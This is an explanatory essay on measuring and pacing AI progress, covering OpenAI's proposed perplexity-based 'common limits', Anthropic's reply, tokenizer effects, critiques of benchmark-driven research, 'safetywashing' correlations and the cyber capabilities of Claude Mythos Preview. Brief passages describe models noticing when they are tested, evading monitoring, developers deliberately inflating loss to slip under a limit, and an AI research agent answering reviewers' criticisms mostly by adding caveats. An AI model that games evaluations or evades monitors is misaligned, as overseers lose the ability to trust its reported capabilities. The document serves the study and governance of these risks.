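Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as an assistant should. After pretraining, perplexity measures how well the model predicts text.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the beginning of the sentence and looks up the probability it assigned to the token that really comes next. For a text of N tokens,

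log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

where p is the probability of token tᵢ given the tokens before it. The first quantity is also known as cross-entropy loss, or simply loss. Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.4. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.92, so the loss is 1.07 and the perplexity is 2.9. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

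Perplexity on a chosen text fits the definition of a benchmark, since the text is fixed and the scoring rule is exact. Nobody has to write questions or grade answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can measure perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, before ordinary benchmarks are useful. A perplexity limit could therefore stop a training run early, while most thresholds apply to a model that already exists.

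*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. For example, two models might answer ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets nine right with an average loss of 0.55. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on eight questions and 0.3 on the other two, so it gets only eight right, but its average loss is 0.33. The second model has the lower perplexity, despite being less accurate, because it is more confident.

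### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal perplexity measurements and argued that the industry should use them for safety. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly a matter of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, the industry should track progress in the predictor, whatever companies build on it.

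Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but did not know what they would be. He also expected that, at the same time, methods for checking a model's behaviour would get worse and models would notice more often that they were being tested. The post therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

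This would be a form of pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities grow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for pacing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the new proposal to the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards.

Under its framework, OpenAI starts with a harm and looks for a test, while Pachocki starts with a test and leaves the harm open, which is sensible because people may fail to guess which dangerous capability comes next. But a regulator can learn very little from a perplexity figure about what to fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki listed this weak connection to practical tests as a challenge, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, progress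 made outside pretraining, and the unknown minimum loss. Loss can never reach zero, because some text is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows how much further it can fall.

A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said, speaking personally, that perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the argument that much of the recent acceleration comes from more efficient use of computing power, and that a limit such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations doesn't capture those efficiency gains.

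### How fast the loss is falling

METR analyzed the published figures two days later. The figures covered 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the trend in log-perplexity with two straight lines that met in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year after it, or seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR later gave a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

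The difference greatly affects how soon models would reach a limit. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of about 0.904. Reducing that to 0.70 would take more than nine years at the old rate and about 16 months at the new one.

The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the line is steep because OpenAI is clearing a backlog, and it should flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

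Anthropic's figures, published in December, give this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept declining. A company with a smaller backlog would show a smaller change in trend. Still, one company's delayed work can't easily explain all of the acceleration at both companies.

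The measurement itself could be wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this. That change makes the older part of the trend less reliable, but it came too early to explain a break in 2026.

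### Anthropic's reply

Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic to publish its own loss figures or explain why loss was a poor measure. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did both. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

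Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's capability index, a single number that combines results from many benchmarks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the index scores, and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese report, adds the approximate losses.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
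|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly compares GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

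Anthropic made the index, which is one reason for caution. *Epoch AI*, a short reference page about the research organization of that name, says that Anthropic adapted Epoch's public index and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Outsiders can't easily check the 15.5 points. But the general conclusion doesn't depend on that figure, because OpenAI's chart also shows GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, despite almost three years of progress between them.

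Loss and capability have also diverged the other way. According to Techkoll, loss fell suddenly in early 2026, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching break. METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Most benchmarks let a model reason at length before it answers, whereas perplexity only scores the next token. If they are right, perplexity and the indexes measure partly separate kinds of progress, and a limit on one would not stop the other.

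Kaplan's second objection was that a company could avoid the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening its model, while giving up almost nothing. Loss has been informative partly because developers have so far wanted it to be as low as possible. A limit would give them their first strong reason to want it higher.

The third was that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This is the most worrying of the three because a limit that moves effort into a riskier kind of training could leave people worse off than having no limit, whereas one that misses some progress is only incomplete.

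Kaplan proposed tracking, along with loss, a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also said it would share data with OpenAI and keep supporting outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

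The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest, since Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had named progress outside pretraining as a problem. Several measures are harder to evade than one, but they need a rule for combining them. If crossing any one limit stops development, a single faulty test can halt a company. If a model must cross all of them, a developer can avoid stopping by keeping just one score low. Benchmarks also run out of hard tasks, which weakens the capability index but not perplexity.

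### Comparing companies with different tokenizers

On the day the proposal appeared, David Manheim pointed out a problem with comparing companies. Anthropic's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Manheim writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that this makes Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit than they are.

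Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.4. Its loss on the word is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Another model splits the word into "choc", with a probability of 0.5, and "olate", with a probability of 0.8 after "choc". The probability of the whole word is still 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the total loss is the same, but averaged over two tokens it is 0.46 per token.

The effect carries over to a whole file. If two models predict 4,000 characters of code equally well, with a total loss of 900, the results might be

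900 / 1,000 tokens = 0.90 per token

900 / 1,300 tokens = 0.69 per token

The second figure falls in the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, though the models differ only in their tokenizers. Dividing by characters gives both models the same score, 0.225. OpenAI researchers replied to Manheim that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard.

They are right about the adjustment, though it isn't enough by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and some code is easier to predict than other code, so for now outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. A common limit would need a common text that no company had trained on and that somebody other than the companies kept secret.

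### Would a perplexity limit slow anything down?

The fullest independent assessment came from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants it to slow down. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing.

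They agree with Kaplan that companies could game the number, and give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives those tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that at once. A less obvious version might give a probability of one in a million to harmless tokens that make up one in 500 tokens in the test. The loss on each would be ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, which would raise the average loss by nearly 0.03, about the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

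Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would still be unclear. For example, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at a time for good engineering reasons, and its perplexity would no longer mean the same thing. Pachocki's post doesn't name anyone to decide such cases. Manheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, as long as nobody deliberately sabotages it.

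Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call overhang. Under a limit, researchers would go on discovering better training methods without using them in a large model. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could abandon the limit and very quickly catch up with where it would have been. They would therefore restrict progress on the methods as well. Other forms of pacing have similar problems. Companies that move computing power away from capability research can move it back, and those that delay releases accumulate more capable models internally. A delay followed by a sudden jump can still be worthwhile if people use the extra time well.

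They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that further reinforcement learning might turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite a cap on perplexity. In that case the cap would have come too late to stop the development that worries them most. They still support it, mainly because a first shared standard could be amended, and companies could add limits on later stages of training.

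Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, preferred caps on computing power or enforced delays before deployment. He also pointed out that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which is a problem for almost any threshold of this kind. Pachocki's milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, would need its own test to show that the new monitors work, and Kaplan concedes that there is not yet a real science of alignment to base that test on.

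## The case against steering AI by benchmarks

A benchmark for new antibiotics and a common limit on perplexity both rest on the assumption that somebody can turn what society wants into a score, and that the score will do more good than harm. Critics object that choosing the tasks is a value judgement that only looks technical, that skills which are easy to score crowd out the rest, and that any good capability test speeds up AI development in general. The first two objections limit how people should use benchmarks. Only the third could rule out steering AI by benchmarks altogether, and only under certain assumptions.

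### Values in the choice of tasks

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that the word both describes and praises. Someone therefore has to decide which abilities deserve the praise before anyone can measure intelligence. Binet and Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties, and that purpose helped determine what counted as ability.

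Psychologists have tried to avoid the problem with statistics. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman estimated a single hidden factor, known as g, that accounts for what the results have in common. The calculation involves no opinion about which abilities are good, but researchers still choose the tasks for it. They also defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict health, education and success at work, which matter because people value them.

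The same thing happens when AI researchers average several tasks into one score:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ

where sᵢ is the result on task i and wᵢ is its weight. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, gives eight tasks equal weight. Suppose a smaller benchmark has two tasks, and model A scores 90 and 60 on them while model B scores 70 on both. A wins by 75 to 70. If the designers add a test of recognizing abusive text, on which A scores 45 and B scores 70, then B wins by 70 to 65. Leaving that test out gives it a weight of zero, which is as much a choice as any other weight. SuperGLUE has no such task, while HELM, a broader benchmark from Stanford University, does.

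Allocating resources by test results can also make the test seem like a good choice. If schools give more resources to pupils with high IQ scores, those pupils will probably do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted their success. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li see a similar loop in AI, where neural networks do well on the current benchmarks, attract most of the money and working hours, and then do better still. Nobody knows how well a rival approach would have done with the same investment.

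The argument has since spread from single benchmarks to the aims of the field. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li among the many researchers who dispute the meaning of "intelligence" and "generality", the two ideas that make up artificial general intelligence.

Branford and Kraft are more concerned with who makes the choice. They find four of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's five "faces of oppression" in AI benchmarking. Researchers everywhere work to raise the scores, but rich companies are best placed to profit from the results (exploitation). Groups without enough computing power can't compete (marginalization), and many of those who can compete have no say over the rules (powerlessness). The standards of a few Western institutions are treated as universal (cultural imperialism).

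Branford and Kraft's clearest example is language. Most popular language-model benchmarks test only English, so a company that wants a high score has little reason to pay for data in other languages. Its models then serve speakers of those languages badly but still rank as the best on the benchmark. Although nobody has to intend this harm, Branford and Kraft call the injustice "avoidable" because the large companies have the power to change the system and haven't done so.

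"Oppression" seems too strong a word for the situation of AI researchers, most of whom could work on something else, though their careers would suffer somewhat. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that these researchers resemble the professionals whom Young contrasted with the powerless. The word fits speakers of neglected languages much better, since they get a worse product and had no part in choosing the benchmark.

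The best reply comes from Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves, who want to keep benchmarks but ask designers to state their values openly, since no benchmark can be neutral. They cite HELM as a good example. Its creators picked tasks from socially important uses of language models, scored them on several measures besides accuracy, and said what was missing. Designers make a value judgement when they choose what to measure, such as whether a model can find tumours, but after that only evidence should decide the result.

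Reporting several scores makes it harder to steer AI development, because developers no longer have a single number as a clear target. If a benchmark reports accuracy and fairness separately, each developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and different developers will choose differently. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models", the paper that introduced HELM, also recognizes this trade-off.

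Openness also gives no power to the people the designers overlooked. Branford and Kraft want communities to run their own local evaluations and to be able to dispute the criteria. They are wary of sites such as Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote on which model gave the better answer, because companies can use that free labour to improve their products.

Still, the objection damages existing benchmarks more than it damages proposals for new ones. SuperGLUE presented eight convenient tasks as a measure of general language understanding. Frazier's list of eye disease, antibiotics and floods is openly a judgment about what society should want, so anyone who disagrees can see what to argue with.

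### What is easy to score crowds out the rest

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on AI that supports patients, found that language models kept producing texts that upset them. In March 2025 a journalist suggested to him that people are less interested in capabilities that standard benchmarks can't assess, such as the greater emotional sensitivity of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter (2025) calls this circular, because people take little interest in benchmarks of emotional skills, so they treat the skills as less important and become even less interested in the benchmarks. He had tried and failed to get support for such a benchmark.

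Developers were competing on mathematics and science questions that, according to Reiter, very few users asked. Coding was an exception, since many people use language models to write software. But even there, many researchers chose HumanEval, a simple test, over the more realistic SWE-bench, which is complicated and expensive to run.

Reiter wants a wider range of benchmarks, including ones for skills that users care about. He liked the stated aim of HELM Capabilities, a newer Stanford suite, but was disappointed that it had two overlapping tests of academic knowledge and none of applied work such as software development. His complaint supports Krier and Wang, who want public money for tests that companies and academics neglect.

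In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) object to letting one rule dominate the selection of research, a problem that more benchmarks would not solve for them. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also find a second use, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive.

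Critics of steering AI by benchmarks cite AlphaFold2, which won the protein contest CASP in 2020 with an architecture adapted from one that grew out of research on machine translation. CASP's organizers had an exact measure of success, but they could not have known that progress would depend partly on translation research. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, also appeared in work on a different problem, a 1970 master's thesis, written in Finnish, about rounding errors.

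Lotfi and colleagues think the case against steering by benchmarks is stronger for safety than for capability. People can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but they are still arguing about what makes a system safe or aligned with human values. If the whole field adopts one measure of safety, such as the rate at which models refuse harmful requests, developers may improve that number for years without finding out what they should have measured.

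The historical evidence is weaker than the argument, because all of these ideas survived. Lotfi and colleagues also cite the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a way of training one network to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. The paper didn't claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, which suggests that benchmark results were not the only thing that counted.

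Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe an invention that never happened. They compare their position to protecting biodiversity without knowing which species will prove essential. They also cite a study that found the variety of topics in AI research had stagnated, though they admit that computing costs and the growth of industry may be partly responsible.

They propose modest changes, such as conferences accepting some papers for their novelty and others for their benchmark results, and funders supporting unfashionable work for a limited time. They describe these measures as hedges and want benchmarking to continue. A government could follow their advice and also fund TELOS, since the pilot would leave nearly all research money where it is.

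Reinforcement learning makes crowding out a more immediate problem, because choosing what to score also affects what a model practises. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.

Their evidence comes from an experiment on AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found two research teams that had submitted papers to a leading conference but had not yet made them public. The experimenters gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

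The agents did all of the engineering without help, but human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews, none of which recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent.

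Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, but companies have released stronger models since. An experiment at a single point in time can also show a gap but not that the gap is growing.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people are confusing AI being worse at some tasks with AI not improving at them. One of Todd's examples is LMCA, a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both rate the quality of each argument, and a model's score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'. Models have improved steadily for three years and, if the trend continues, will match human experts in the first half of 2028. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual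 reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, but thinks they are probably still improving fast.

This is a good answer to Reiter, because it shows that people can build tests for skills that seem impossible to score. It is a less complete answer to Kapoor and colleagues, because most of Todd's examples are benchmarks, which can't measure how fast AI is improving at things nobody has managed to benchmark. Todd has some other evidence, such as a roughly threefold rise in spending on AI for legal work in 2026.

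Evaluators can also assess open-ended work without a benchmark. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes CRUX, a project that gives agents long real-world tasks and closely studies what they do. In its first trial, an agent had to develop and publish a mobile app. A government can learn what AI can do from such trials, but they are too slow and expensive to use for training. A thousand attempts at the research task above could cost up to $3 million in model credits, and experts would have to spend days on each review.

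The objection therefore rules out steering by benchmarks alone, and it makes benchmarks a poor choice for goals that nobody can yet score well. The case for them remains strong where people can agree on what counts as success and the test lacks only funding.

### Good tests speed up AI development

Some people who worry about AI risk would rather have fewer capability tests, however well chosen. In a February post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked whether such work does more good than harm on average ("EV" stands for expected value). The post lists four possible benefits: benchmarks could improve forecasts, help verify international treaties, show when a warning is needed, and indicate which defences people need to build. The main drawback is faster AI development.

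Michael Dickens said the biggest cost of benchmarks by far is that they make progress more visible, which attracts investment, and help companies learn how to build more powerful systems. Nick Laing added that a clear target encourages companies to race for first place. He thought the overall effect was probably negative unless benchmarks contributed to a slowdown or a change in policy, which seemed unlikely to him.

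A simple formula separates the points in dispute:

expected value = pB − C

where p is the chance that the results lead to useful action, B is the benefit of that action, and C is the harm from faster development. A benchmark is worth building if p is greater than C/B. If the harm is a fiftieth of the possible benefit, for example, a chance of more than 2% is enough.

Dickens and Laing think p is very low. According to Dickens, people with power ignore worrying results. Anthropic and OpenAI found that recent models might have crossed thresholds for help with chemical or biological weapons, and released them anyway. This example is weaker than it sounds, because a threshold such as OpenAI's High level requires safeguards but doesn't forbid release. Adding safeguards is a useful action, but a much smaller one than the slowdown Laing has in mind.

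The usual reply about C is that large companies already have private tests, such as those in Anthropic's capability index, so a public one tells them little new but teaches everybody else a lot. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures on how AI agents handle the kind of work the company does. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Without such figures, outsiders would have to guess how close AI is to automating AI research.

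Companies still want tests from outside. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create the FrontierMath benchmark, and Branford and Kraft report that the two kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI may have wanted the publicity more than the measurements, but publicity also attracts investment, which is one of the effects Dickens fears.

Supporters of steering say that a benchmark for a neglected capability is valuable because no company would build it. They can't also argue that the same benchmark won't speed anything up because companies already have one. That argument is strong for coding, which every large developer tests, but weak for the new targets that BlueDot or TELOS would fund.

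One alternative is to measure behaviour instead of capabilities. Some safety researchers argue that capabilities will improve whatever outsiders do, whereas habits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) could get better or worse. To measure sycophancy, an evaluator might write 200 conversations in which the user is wrong about a fact, and have a second model count how often the tested model agrees. Companies have less reason to build such a test themselves, particularly if agreeable models keep customers coming back. A public ranking that helped companies reduce sycophancy faster would be welcome.

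This is close to Duan's hope for a race to the top on honesty, and it is probably a better use of a safety researcher's time. But a model that contradicted everyone would score a perfect 0%, so the evaluator also needs conversations in which the user is right. Behaviour tests also can't replace benchmarks for the capabilities society wants, because a model that behaves well may still be no help in developing a vaccine.

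A benchmark for a capability that society wants is meant to speed up progress on that capability. Benchmarks can accelerate or steer AI only by influencing what developers do. If they have little influence, they are harmless in this respect but also useless for steering. If they do have an influence, the harm depends on how far the improvement spreads to other capabilities. The objection that benchmarks accelerate AI is decisive for people who think that AI is already advancing too fast and that progress on the chosen task would noticeably speed up the rest. Such a spillover could well follow from a benchmark for automating AI research, but it is much less plausible for a benchmark on distributing protective equipment in a pandemic.

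## Can testing tell wanted and dangerous capabilities apart?

A government that pays for a benchmark in vaccine design wants better vaccines, but it doesn't want anyone who asks to get better advice on growing viruses. A threshold for biological weapons is meant to restrict weapons knowledge without restricting medicine. Both plans depend on society being able to separate the capabilities it wants to encourage from the ones it wants to watch. Benchmark results give some reason to doubt that it can, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others too.

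### One number for many benchmarks

Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, the basis of Anthropic's own index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They place models and benchmarks on one scale and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

This is Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' equation for capability, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means the tasks are all about equally hard, so a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

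Suppose there is a benchmark for designing vaccines, with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, and another for making pathogens more dangerous, with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 5. The equation predicts these scores:

| Model's ability | Vaccine benchmark | Pathogen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 8% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 92% |

In this model, a developer can't raise one score without raising the other, so the two capabilities are separated only by the order in which they arrive. That order can still be useful, because a rule that stopped development at 50% on the pathogen benchmark would take effect after most of the progress on vaccines. If vaccine design were the harder task, the same rule would block it.

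To estimate the real values, Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program adjusted each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4o had an ability of 1.77 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The best models were gaining about 0.55 a year, so going from 2.0 to 2.5, as in the example, would take about 11 months.

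Ho and colleagues use a single number to describe what a model can do. They chose it for simplicity and admit that it can't fully capture a model's abilities, but it predicts benchmark scores surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fit between predicted and actual scores (R², which is 1 for perfect predictions) averaged 0.81. Some models did not match the predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call these differences weak evidence that the companies are training for different things.

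Scores that rise together don't prove that one skill produces the other. Children's height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Likewise, most new models have had more computing power, more data and better training methods than earlier ones, which would improve both vaccine design and virus work. The index covers a period when companies were improving nearly everything, so it doesn't show whether training on vaccine design in particular would also make models more dangerous.

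### "Safetywashing"

A group led by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, studied how far safety tests measure anything besides general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety. BlueDot's warning about general skills described in safety language concerns much the same problem, which this study measures.

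Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models twelve ordinary capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated the weighted combination of the twelve scores along which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They also tested the models on safety benchmarks, turning the scores round where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and checked whether the two rankings agreed. The measure of agreement was Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

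ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
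| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | shows less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | lacks knowledge useful for attacks | −86.0% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as safety work. Ren and colleagues complain that developers such as Google DeepMind reported one of these benchmarks, BBQ Disambiguated, as a measure of safety. Its scores had a 76.8% correlation with general capability, and its creators had included it only for comparison with a better test of bias.

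Ren and colleagues inverted the WMDP scores, so a higher score means less dangerous knowledge. The correlation of −86% therefore means that knowledge useful for cyberattacks grew almost in step with general capability. The figure was −87.5% for biology and −81.1% for chemistry. Since the capability score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the twelve ordinary benchmarks, a typical one should have a correlation of about √0.708, or 84%, with it. By this measure, the three tests of dangerous knowledge tracked general capability about as closely as an ordinary benchmark does.

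These models are old, and they range in size from half a billion parameters to nearly 300 times that. Almost any two skills will rise together across such a mixed group, and the correlations would probably be lower among models of similar strength. Ren and colleagues recommend checking the correlations again whenever training methods change. Ho and colleagues' newer, larger dataset also shows a strong common factor among capability benchmarks, but it wasn't designed to test safety benchmarks, so it can't update the figures in the table.

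The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. Calibration, for instance, is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues split the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

where refinement is the average of p(1 − p), and p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Both have perfect calibration, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, because the first model knows more. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure based on calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. The Brier score suits a contest in forecasting drug trials, where knowing more is the whole idea, but it is a poor target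 for anyone who wants models to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of a dual-use capability, one that can be used for good or harm. Defenders and attackers both have to find a program's flaws.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes it as a general-purpose language model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic didn't release it to the public, but gave a few major technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access".

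Mythos's skill at hacking seems to have come largely from its general improvement as a model. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, argued that Mythos was on trend given its size and the time that had passed, and that the important change was that developers could make models bigger again. Zvi thought this growth had taken cyber capabilities past a frightening level, but that the model's other abilities were probably less alarming. If so, Anthropic got a dangerous capability from the same growth that improved the useful ones, though some capabilities become dangerous sooner than others.

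Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model early. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin.

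Others soon concluded that the alarm was excessive. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported a month after the launch that people in the security industry were reacting more calmly than governments. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity seemed as strong as Mythos in outside tests, and that results might depend on how well people directed and checked the models.

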